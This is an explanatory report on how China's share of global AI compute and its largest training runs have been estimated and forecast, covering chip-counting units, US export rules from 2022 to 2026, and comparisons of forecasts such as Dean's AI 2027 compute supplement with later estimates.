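# China's Share of Global AI Compute and the Size of Its Training Runs: Forecasts and Outcomes

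## What is being forecast?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized processors running for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which ones it may sell to China. Analysts have been forecasting the consequences ever since: how much computing power China would have for AI, how large its biggest AI data centers would become, and whether its models would fall behind American ones. Many of these forecasts can now be compared with later estimates.

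"Compute" is the computing power available for training and running AI systems. Forecasts about Chinese compute concern three quantities. China's compute share is its compute divided by the world's. The size of its largest cluster is the number, or the combined speed, of the AI chips networked to work on one job. The training compute of its largest models is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one.

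China's share of global AI compute and the size of its training runs need not move together. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the national total is the wrong thing to watch. China could have far fewer chips than the United States and still concentrate enough of them in one place for a single laboratory to match an American training run. He expects this approach to stop working once a single frontier model needs millions of chips.

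A large cluster doesn't guarantee a large training run either, because developers also use compute for experiments and for answering users' queries. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) expected the leading AI company of 2027 to use 35% of its compute for research experiments and 20% for generating training data.

### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is measured by the total FLOP it uses, and the size of a chip or cluster by its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Very large speeds are often given in EFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s.

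A chip's speed is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the numbers it processes. Dean puts Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, at 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so a thousand H100s make one EFLOPS. The same chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. CSIS gives a speed of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which the chip can reach only at 8-bit precision and with a feature that skips zeros in suitably arranged data. Two EFLOPS totals for the same building can therefore differ by a factor of four even if they are based on the same number of chips.

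Analysts get around some of this by converting chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same rated speed. In its AI hardware database, *AI Chip Owners*, the research institute Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100e. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate.

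Dean converts by a slightly different measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which US export rules also use. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The two conversions give the same result for most chips, since halving the bit length usually doubles the speed and leaves the product unchanged. They give different results for a chip with an unusually fast 4-bit mode, because TPP takes the highest product at any precision and Epoch AI uses only the 8-bit speed.

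H100e measures arithmetic speed, so it suits training better than inference, which is running a finished model for users. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but is arguably better than an H100 at serving a model. Counting in H100e therefore understates the inference capacity of a country with many H20s. The distortion also affects global figures. World capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an Epoch AI index that includes memory and communication between chips, compared with 2.6-fold for compute alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

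It is also easy to confuse the stock of compute with annual additions to it. The stock is everything sold or installed up to a date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts this cumulative world capacity above 15 million H100e. Epoch AI also measures additions, and finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. In a market growing this fast, the latest year's additions can exceed those of all earlier years combined. Dean, for example, forecast production of 60 million H100e for 2027 and a stock of 100 million at the end of that year.

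A country's share of the world's AI compute stock can be quite different from its share of the compute added in a year, and either number could appear in a headline. Suppose China holds 1 million H100e out of a world stock of 10 million, which is 10%. Over the next year the world adds another 10 million, and China gets half a million of them. Its share of additions is then 5%, and its share of the stock falls to 7.5%.

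Epoch AI dates most chips by when the vendor books the revenue, but chips can take weeks or months after delivery to start running in a data center.

### Owned, located and used

A Malaysian firm could buy an Nvidia chip, install it in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and rent it over the internet to a Chinese company that uses it to train a model. That compute could be counted as either Malaysia's or China's.

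The chip is Malaysian by ownership and location but Chinese by use. An estimate of China's compute share will therefore include it only if the estimate counts chips by user. If the Chinese company had bought the chip and left it in Johor, it would be Chinese by ownership and use but still Malaysian by location. If a smuggler had taken it to a buyer in Shenzhen, it would be Chinese by all three measures, though it might be missing from the sales records.

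Published estimates differ on these points. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so the Johor chip does not appear under China. Their "China" category covers mainland buyers who went through official channels, plus Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI assumes go mostly to the mainland. Smuggled chips are in a separate category that the reader has to switch on. Epoch AI tracks chips' location in another database, which its *Geopolitics of AI* describes as drawing on customs records and domestic production. Its *AI Chip Users* estimates each company's use.

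American developers also rent compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading ones, own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The choice of counting method matters more for countries, because it determines which country is credited with a chip rented across a border.

Dean estimated that at the end of 2024, China's four biggest technology companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) owned 9% of the world's AI compute, while China used 14%. The difference comes from his assumption about another 9%, which belonged to owners outside both the United States and the Chinese four. He assumed that Chinese users had about half of it, since much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. Dean allowed that some of those chips might have been smuggled into China. The 14% is therefore an estimate of the compute China used, not of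 the compute located in China.

The cases also differ legally. Moving a restricted chip into China without a license is smuggling, but Epoch AI notes that renting the same chip in Johor is generally permitted under current US controls, provided that the customer is not on a sanctions list and the use is not forbidden.

### Training compute

Outsiders usually estimate the training compute of a language model with one multiplication:

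training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass then calculates how every parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP.

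The word "active" matters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts take up memory but do no arithmetic on that token in the forward or backward pass, so their parameters add nothing to its FLOP count.

A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 500 billion parameters in the calculation would give a figure ten times too high.

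Analysts can use the same number to estimate how long a cluster would need to train the model. Chips never reach their rated speed on a real job, and Dean assumes that they reach 40% of it. An H100 would then do about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP each second, so a thousand of them would need roughly 87 days for this model and ten thousand would need under nine. Analysts can also estimate training compute from the number of chips, the days they ran and their utilization, which helps when a developer has published the hardware but not the token count.

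Both methods cover one successful run and normally exclude failed attempts and the many small experiments that precede it. The formula also ignores some computation that grows with the length of the text, and it fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model must also generate much of its own training data.

### Three meanings of "gap"

Forecasters often say that the compute gap between the United States and China will widen or narrow. That claim can have at least three meanings, and the same data can show the gap widening under one and narrowing under another.

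Suppose the United States has 2 million H100e at the end of year one, 10 million at the end of year two and 30 million at the end of year three. China has 2 million at the end of year two and 10 million at the end of year three.

| Measure | End of year two | End of year three | The gap has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 8 million H100e | 20 million H100e | widened |
| Ratio (US to China) | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 | narrowed |
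| Lag | 12 months | 12 months | not changed |

The lag is how long ago the United States had the stock that China has now. China's stocks of 2 million at the end of year two and 10 million at the end of year three each equal the American stock one year earlier, so the lag is one year in both cases.

CSIS's forecast for the end of 2025 gives both of the first two measures. Harithas put the United States 9.5 million AI chips ahead of China and called this a three-fold advantage. (He gives China's total as 4.6 million in some places and 4.8 million in another; the difference of 9.5 million fits the higher one.) Both are fair descriptions of the same estimate, but readers can't tell from the 9.5 million alone how large China's total is relative to the American one. Both measures count chips rather than H100e, and Harithas says that the gap in compute is larger because the American chips are faster.

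The lag implied by a given compute ratio depends on how fast the leader is growing. If US compute multiplies by a constant factor g each year and exceeds China's by a factor r, China's lag in years is log r ÷ log g. With the US stock growing 2.5-fold a year, a five-to-one ratio means a lag of about 21 months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the same ratio would mean 28 months.

The capability lag is separate from the compute lag. It is the number of months between a US model reaching some level on a test and a Chinese model matching it. It depends on compute, but also on how well each side's researchers use their compute, so neither lag can be predicted from the other alone.

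### The export rules, 2022 to 2026

Every forecast of Chinese compute assumes something about which chips China may buy, and the United States has changed the answer several times.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, announced license requirements for sending China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and goods for supercomputers or advanced chip factories (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, nearly the same chips with slower connections, which it could sell to China.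 The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained on H800s.

In October 2023, BIS closed that route with the *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to the National Law Review, the rule dropped connection speed from the test and added a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses too. Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to fit under the new limits.

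In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (December 2024), BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need and that South Korean firms mostly make. The rule also covered foreign-made HBM that fell under US jurisdiction. It did not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so it affected China's ability to make AI chips but did not restrict the H20. The same package controlled 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organizations to the Entity List, the US register of restricted parties.

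In April 2025, the US government required a license for the H20 as well. ChinaTalk dates the end of that run of sales to the same month.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS issued on January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial for applications to export such chips to China with case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips before export. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one exportable to China before the rule change,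 and 3.54 times after it.

The January rule also distinguishes between where a chip is located, who controls the company receiving it, and who uses it remotely. A Chinese company seeking H200s for a data center in China gets the case-by-case review, but the presumption of denial still applies if the chips are for its own data center in Johor. An exporter seeking case-by-case review must list any remote users who are in China or whose parent company is headquartered there.

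## How much of the world's AI compute does China have, and why do estimates differ?

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to more than half, mainly because they count different things. Chinese companies owned between 5% and 6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, counting only chips they bought through official channels. About 9% or 10% was in China, including smuggled chips. Chinese developers could use perhaps 14%, including foreign chips they rent, though that estimate is much less certain. The Chinese government also publishes totals, each equal to about 6% to 8% of the world stock on the same date.

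### Chips by owner

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, as of the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

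Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each vendor has sold, mostly from the vendor's revenue and the average price of a chip. It then divides those chips among owners, using the rules its *Methodology* sets out for each vendor.

Most of the work in Epoch AI's estimate goes into dividing Nvidia's American sales among its customers, which matters least for China's share. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue using outside analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, and attributes about 21% of the 2025 data-center total to Microsoft and about 13% to Meta. A mistake in this split would assign chips to the wrong American company but wouldn't change China's share, because Epoch AI estimates Chinese purchases separately and the world total would stay the same.

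Chinese purchases from Nvidia are easier to identify. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought every A800, H800 and H20. About $500 million of H20s went to a customer elsewhere, but the effect on the estimate is negligible. Nvidia never published separate sales for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI estimates their numbers from Chinese customers' total purchases while those chips were on sale. It also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the first export controls. Its median estimate for all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e.

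Epoch AI counts all of Huawei's Ascend chips as Chinese, and ChinaTalk, using the same data, estimates that they total about 700,000 H100e. Adding the Nvidia chips and a small number from AMD gives about 1.1 million H100e, or 5.6% of 20 million, which is consistent with "just over 5%".

China's share has fallen over time because the rest of the world bought chips faster. Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100e in 2025 as in 2024, while its official sales to China stopped partway through 2025. The five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their combined share from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China's stock kept growing, with an increasing part of the growth coming from Huawei, which overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI compute in 2025. That comparison uses rated speeds,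 and Huawei's chips may fall further short of their rated speeds in practice than Nvidia's do.

The 5% leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out the output of Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, because the dataset covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. ChinaTalk's counts for nine smaller Chinese makers total about 200,000 H100e, which would raise the share by roughly one percentage point.

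The third omission is smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI has a separate median estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025. Nvidia sold these chips, so they are already in the world total, under "Other" owners. Moving them to China raises its share from 5.6% to about 9% without changing the world total. The "5%" and "9%" figures attributed to Epoch AI may therefore come from the same dataset, with the smuggling option off for the first and on for the second.

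### Chips by location and by use

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares come from its customs-based database of chip locations.

The difference between the 5% and 10% estimates does not show that China's share grew. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, so the two methods should give similar answers for chips bought openly. They can differ for smuggled chips, which are physically in China whoever the paperwork names as the buyer. Adding smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese makers brings the ownership estimate to nearly 10%. The match is encouraging, but some of it could be luck, because the two estimates cover different periods and customs records don't identify every AI chip.

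The 72% for the United States is also close to the 71% that the five American companies own, but this similarity means little. Those companies run data centers in many countries, and many chips in the United States belong to other owners.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) gives an older and higher estimate of China's share by location. It uses public information on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and adds up the performance of those in each country. The United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%.

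These shares cover only the systems for which Pilz and colleagues found public evidence, and they could be too high or too low. Chinese operators may hide more than American ones, particularly if they have restricted chips, which is why staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. That doesn't make 15% a lower bound on China's share, because American companies also own many chips in data centers they have never described publicly. If the dataset misses more of those than it misses in China, 15% is too high. Sales data avoid this problem, since a vendor has to report its revenue whether or not the customer announces a cluster. The sales and customs estimates are therefore better evidence of the national share, while the supercomputer dataset is more useful for the size of individual clusters.

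ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute that Chinese developers can use. It added about 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and 1,026,000 of foreign compute that Chinese customers use remotely. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of a world stock of 20 million. Without the remote compute, it is 1.8 million, or 9%, which is close to the customs estimate.

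ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, or 9% to 24% of the world's AI compute. The weakest part is the estimate of remote compute, which comes from a simulation built on reports of particular data centers, with a multiplier for those nobody has found. A companion article instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared results only after finishing. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but with ranges this wide it could easily be chance, and ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

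### China's official totals

Chinese officials publish national totals for "intelligent computing", their term for compute suited to AI. They report these totals in EFLOPS or in PFLOPS, a unit a thousand times smaller, and often omit the numerical precision.

One of the official figures clearly belongs to a different series. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put China's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, according to an article carried by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). For the first quarter of 2025, the ministry put intelligent computing alone at 748 EFLOPS, as the Digital China Summit (2025) reported. China can't have installed seven times its existing AI compute in three months, and 748 EFLOPS is far above the earlier total for all computing. The most likely explanation is that the earlier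 figures measure performance on 32-bit numbers and the later one on 16-bit numbers, which AI chips can process many times faster.

Foreign analysts most often quote a figure of 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025. An MIIT vice minister announced it that August without giving a precision, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Mengying Tao of the consultancy Sinolytics labels it FP16, meaning 16-bit, in *China's AI compute centers* (2025). Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, later reported 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16 for the end of June 2026, an increase of 177% in a year. Dividing 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789, so the earlier figure must also be FP16.

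The evidence that the 1,882 EFLOPS figure for the end of March 2026 is 16-bit is slightly weaker. Another MIIT vice minister gave the figure on April 21, again without stating its precision, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). *Computing power is productivity* (Shen, 2026) labels it FP16. The National Data Administration, a separate agency, reported 1,590 EFLOPS at FP16 for the end of 2025, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026). The March figure lies between that and the 2,185 EFLOPS for June, as a 16-bit figure should.

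The agencies' figures differ slightly. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure of 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026), about 10% more than the 2,185 EFLOPS. He said this was 50.9% above the end of 2025, which implies the same 1,590 EFLOPS for that date. There seem to be two official counts of the same thing, and the difference between them is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

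### Converting EFLOPS into a share

At 16-bit precision an EFLOPS is a thousand H100e, so China's 788 EFLOPS comes to 788,000 H100e and its 1,882 EFLOPS to 1.88 million.

These figures are 3.9% and 9.4% of the world stock at the end of 2025, which was 20 million H100e. The first percentage is too low because the world stock was much smaller in June 2025, and the second is too high because the stock was larger by March 2026. The percentages therefore overstate the growth in China's share, which appears to more than double in nine months.

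A rough correction assumes that sales grow steadily by the factor of 2.5 a year that Epoch AI finds, so the stock grows at the same rate. Dividing 20 million by the square root of 2.5 takes it back six months, to 12.6 million at the end of June 2025. The same method gives the figures for the other dates.

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | H100e | Share of 20 million | Estimated world stock at that date | Share of that stock |
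|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.79 million | 3.9% | 12.6 million | 6.2% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.59 million | 8.0% | 20 million | 8.0% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.88 million | 9.4% | 25.1 million | 7.5% |
| June 2026 (lower count) | 2,185 | 2.19 million | 10.9% | 31.6 million | 6.9% |
| June 2026 (higher count) | 2,400 | 2.40 million | 12.0% | 31.6 million | 7.6% |

China's share triples in a year if the world's compute stock is held fixed, but stays between 6% and 8% if the stock is allowed to grow. The exact percentages depend on the assumed growth rate (if the world stock had tripled each year, China's June 2025 share would be 6.8%), but the share doesn't triple at any plausible rate.

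The corrected official total doubled in the second half of 2025, adding about 800,000 H100e. That increase is oddly large, because ChinaTalk's count of every AI chip in China, from all sources and all years, is only 1.8 million, and Nvidia's official sales had stopped by then. Some of the increase probably came from chips that Chinese companies had bought earlier and only then switched on. Wider reporting by local data centers could account for more of it. The official totals are therefore better evidence for the level of China's compute than for its growth over a few months.

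China's official total agrees well with outside estimates. At the end of 2025 it was 1.59 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million located in China and roughly 1.1 million in Epoch AI's count of official purchases. The government's number probably misses some smuggled chips, and some of the chips that Chinese companies have bought are probably not running yet. Nothing in the official data suggests a hidden stock several times larger than outsiders believe.

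Two other mistakes can make the official figures seem to conflict with other estimates. The first is to divide a 16-bit total by the H100's speed at lower precision. With the 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s that CSIS quotes for low-precision work, 1,590 EFLOPS at 16 bits would look like only 400,000 H100s, or 2% of the world's stock. The second is to combine a total from one source with a share from another. Tao gives the national total of 788 EFLOPS and, for comparison, an Epoch AI estimate that China has roughly 15% of the world's AI compute, but the 15% is a share of known supercomputers. Dividing the total by that share would put the world's stock at only 5.3 million H100e in June 2025, less than half of what the sales data imply.

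### How CAICT arrived at 52%

The highest estimates come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) put China's share of the world's "smart" computing power at 52% and the United States' share at 19%, according to The Hindu. For total computing power, CAICT ranked the United States first and China second, five percentage points behind.

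The next edition, CAICT's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), put China's total at 202 EFLOPS, which it called 33% of the world's. The total includes general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, so the 33% isn't China's share of AI compute. In support, the paper cites China's shipments over the previous six years of more than 19.6 million general-purpose servers and 500,000 AI servers.

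Those shipments suggest how an estimate of China's AI share could be so high. China bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, by ChinaTalk's count. The A100 was then the leading AI chip, and a typical server held eight, so China's whole supply would have filled about 25,000 servers, or 5% of the AI servers in CAICT's count. The rest must have held older or weaker chips, many of them probably suited to running small models but of little use for training large ones. Counting all AI servers can therefore produce a very different ranking from counting only leading chips.

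The 52% figure is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of A100s, China can't have held half of the compute that mattered for training large models unless it had an enormous supply of some other advanced chip, and there is no sign that it did. Chinese officials now make a more modest claim: in August 2025 the head of the National Data Administration put the country's intelligent computing at 780 EFLOPS and ranked it second in the world, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). Export controls and American spending in the intervening four years could explain some of the fall from 52% to around 7%, but a difference in what the two bodies count must explain much of it.

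### Shares measured in gigawatts

Some comparisons are based on electricity, which is often easier to observe from outside than chips are. China's share looks larger on this measure because its chips do less computing per watt.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with Huawei Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100e. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which runs newer Nvidia chips for OpenAI, had about 510,000 H100e and used 590 megawatts in March 2026. That is 1.16 kilowatts per H100e, so the Huawei site needs about 1.8 times as much power for the same rated computing speed.

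Suppose all of China's compute were as inefficient as Horinger and everyone else's as efficient as Abilene. Out of every 100 H100e in the world, the 5 in China would draw a total of 10.5 kilowatts and the other 95 would draw 110. China would have 5% of the compute but use 8.7% of the power.

The H20 pushes the figure up further. It does 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but is rated at 400 watts, more than half the H100's 700. If power for the rest of the server scales in the same proportion, H20s need about 5.6 kilowatts per H100e. They make up a fifth of the compute that Chinese companies bought officially. If the other four fifths match Horinger, the average is 2.8 kilowatts per H100e and China's share of power rises to a little over 11%.

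However, Abilene is more power-efficient than many other data centers outside China. Many American data centers still run H100s, which need about 1.5 kilowatts each with their servers. If all non-Chinese compute ran on H100s, China's power share would be about 9%. A 9% to 11% share in gigawatts is therefore compatible with a 5% share in H100e. The gigawatt figure is useful for comparing construction and electricity demand, but it overstates how much training China can do.

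### The estimates side by side

| Source | Date | Compute counted | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own and bought through official channels | Just over 5% |
| Chinese official totals, converted to H100e | June 2025 to June 2026 | AI compute located in China, at 16-bit speed | About 6% to 8% |
| Calculation from Epoch AI's efficiency data | End of 2025 | Electric power of officially bought chips | About 9% to 11% |
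| Epoch AI, chip imports | Since 2022, published October 2026 | AI compute located in China, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | About the end of 2025 | Compute that Chinese developers can use, including smuggled and rented chips | About 14% (range 9% to 24%) |
| Pilz and colleagues | Early 2025 | Performance of publicly known AI supercomputers, by location | About 15% |
| CAICT, 2022 edition | 2022 | Computing power of all kinds, including ordinary servers | 33% |
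| CAICT, 2021 edition | 2021 | "Smart" computing power | 52% |

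## What was forecast for China's share, and what happened?

In April 2025, Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of that year, with China's share staying roughly constant at about 12%. The world total turned out close to his figure. His forecast implied 2.2 million H100e for China, about twice what Chinese companies owned through official channels, but he also meant to count smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese developers rent. With those included, the best estimate of China's share is about 14%, a little above his forecast. That estimate is uncertain, so his forecast could have been too high or too low.

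### Early predictions

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smugglers were bringing relatively few AI chips into China and expected larger operations later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) concludes that this prediction appears to have come true. But it covered only smuggling, which is one source of China's chips, so it can't be converted into a share of the world's compute.

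Harithas's CSIS forecast for the end of 2025 counted chips and put China's total at 4.6 or 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's later counts add up to about 4.4 million chips that Chinese customers imported legally or Chinese companies made. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI gives as about 380,000, brings the total to about 4.8 million.

So Harithas was almost exactly right about the number of chips, if he meant to count them this broadly. But the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. About 1.2 million of them come from smaller Chinese makers and average a sixth of an H100's speed. All 4.8 million together are worth only 1.8 million H100e, while the five largest American owners alone had about 14 million. Harithas's three-fold American lead in chips therefore corresponds to a nearly eight-fold lead in compute.

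According to Tao, the market-research firm IDC projected that China would have 1,037 EFLOPS of computing power at the end of 2025 and 2,782 EFLOPS in 2028. China's official total at the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, about 50% more than IDC had projected. By June 2026, the two official counts had reached 79% and 86% of IDC's figure for 2028. IDC and the Chinese government may not count the same machines, although Tao treats IDC's numbers as a continuation of the official series.

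IDC did not forecast China's share, but its forecast and Dean's together imply that the share would fall by more than half. IDC expected Chinese compute to grow 2.7-fold in three years, while Dean expected the world stock to grow more than five-fold in the first two of those years.

### How Dean made his forecast

Dean expected chips to do 1.35 times as much computing per unit of area each year, in line with the historical trend, and manufacturers to produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year. He multiplied these rates to estimate that the world stock would grow about 2.25-fold a year.

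Dean based the 1.65 on the slowest steps in making an AI chip, which were producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. He expected raw capacity for both to double each year, then divided that factor of two by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Silicon wafers were not a constraint, because AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023.

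| Year | H100e produced in the year | World stock at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million |

Growth speeds up slightly in 2027 because Dean assumed that AI systems would by then be helping to design chips.

He expected China's four biggest technology companies to own 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, down from 9% at the end of 2024. He thought export controls would make chips slightly harder for these companies to get, but that the controls would stay poorly enforced and smugglers would supply other Chinese buyers in significant quantities. He also expected Chinese factories to produce large numbers of chips, about three years behind Nvidia's in quality.

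Dean expected China's share of AI compute use to fall from 14% to about 13%, though his summary gives it as "around 12%". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that his forecast supports, also puts China at about 12% in early 2026. Both attribute this share to smuggled chips, older chips bought openly and domestic production.

The 13% doesn't quite follow from Dean's method. His 2024 figure was the four companies' share plus half the share held by owners outside China and the United States. For the end of 2027, he forecast 8% for the four companies and 5% for those other owners, so the same method gives 10.5%. To reach 13%, Chinese users would need all of the other owners' compute or have to rent more from American companies. Dean doesn't explain which he assumed.

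### A second forecast from the same group

*Why America Wins*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that 75% of advanced AI chips were in the United States in 2024, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. It forecasts that these shares will stay about the same through 2027.

The essay's argument is mostly about costs and manufacturing. In 2025, Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. Huawei's best chips still depended on wafers from TSMC. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had worse yields and performance and would still be catching up in 2027. Even with foreign parts, Huawei's newest server system needed about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's to do the same work.

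These numbers point to a slow decline rather than a constant share. If American companies spend four times as much and pay 1.6 times less per unit of compute, they add 6.4 times as much compute each year. Their existing lead was five to one, so the ratio would drift upward. If that purchase ratio held for three years while American and world compute both grew 2.25-fold annually, China's share would fall from 15% to about 12% by the end of 2027. (This assumes that American companies pay what Chinese ones would pay without the controls.)

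The AI Futures Project supports its starting shares with Pilz and colleagues' dataset of publicly known supercomputers, which is an unreliable basis for a national total.

### The world total

Epoch AI's count implies that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so Dean's figure of 18 million was about 10% too low.

If "available" means operating, Dean's forecast was slightly too high. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million were operating, assuming that chips take a quarter of a year to go into service. The totals also differ in coverage, since Dean started from 2 million H100e that existed before 2023, while Epoch AI's ownership data begin in 2022. Neither difference matters much to the result. His forecast was within about 13% on either reading of "available", in a market that was more than doubling every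 year.

Dean's forecasts of 40 million H100e for 2026 and 100 million for 2027 look a little low so far. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for chip sales, it will reach 50 million at the end of 2026 and 125 million a year later, and both forecasts would be 20% too low.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, gives no grade for China's share, which the AI 2027 scenario mentions in its account of early 2026, after the period being graded. The review describes compute growth as "mostly on pace", with a possible exception for the largest training run. Progress across all the quantitative measures was slower, at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. Seven of the 15 predictions behind that figure concerned compute.

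### China's share

Dean's 12% of 18 million is 2.16 million H100e. The table compares that number with later estimates, starting with the narrowest count.

| Compute counted | H100e | Share of 20 million | Compared with 2.16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own through official channels (Epoch AI) | 1.1 million | 5.6% | 48% lower |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 1.8 million | 9% | 18% lower |
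| All chips located in China (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | 9% | 16% lower |
| The same, plus compute rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 14% | 31% higher |

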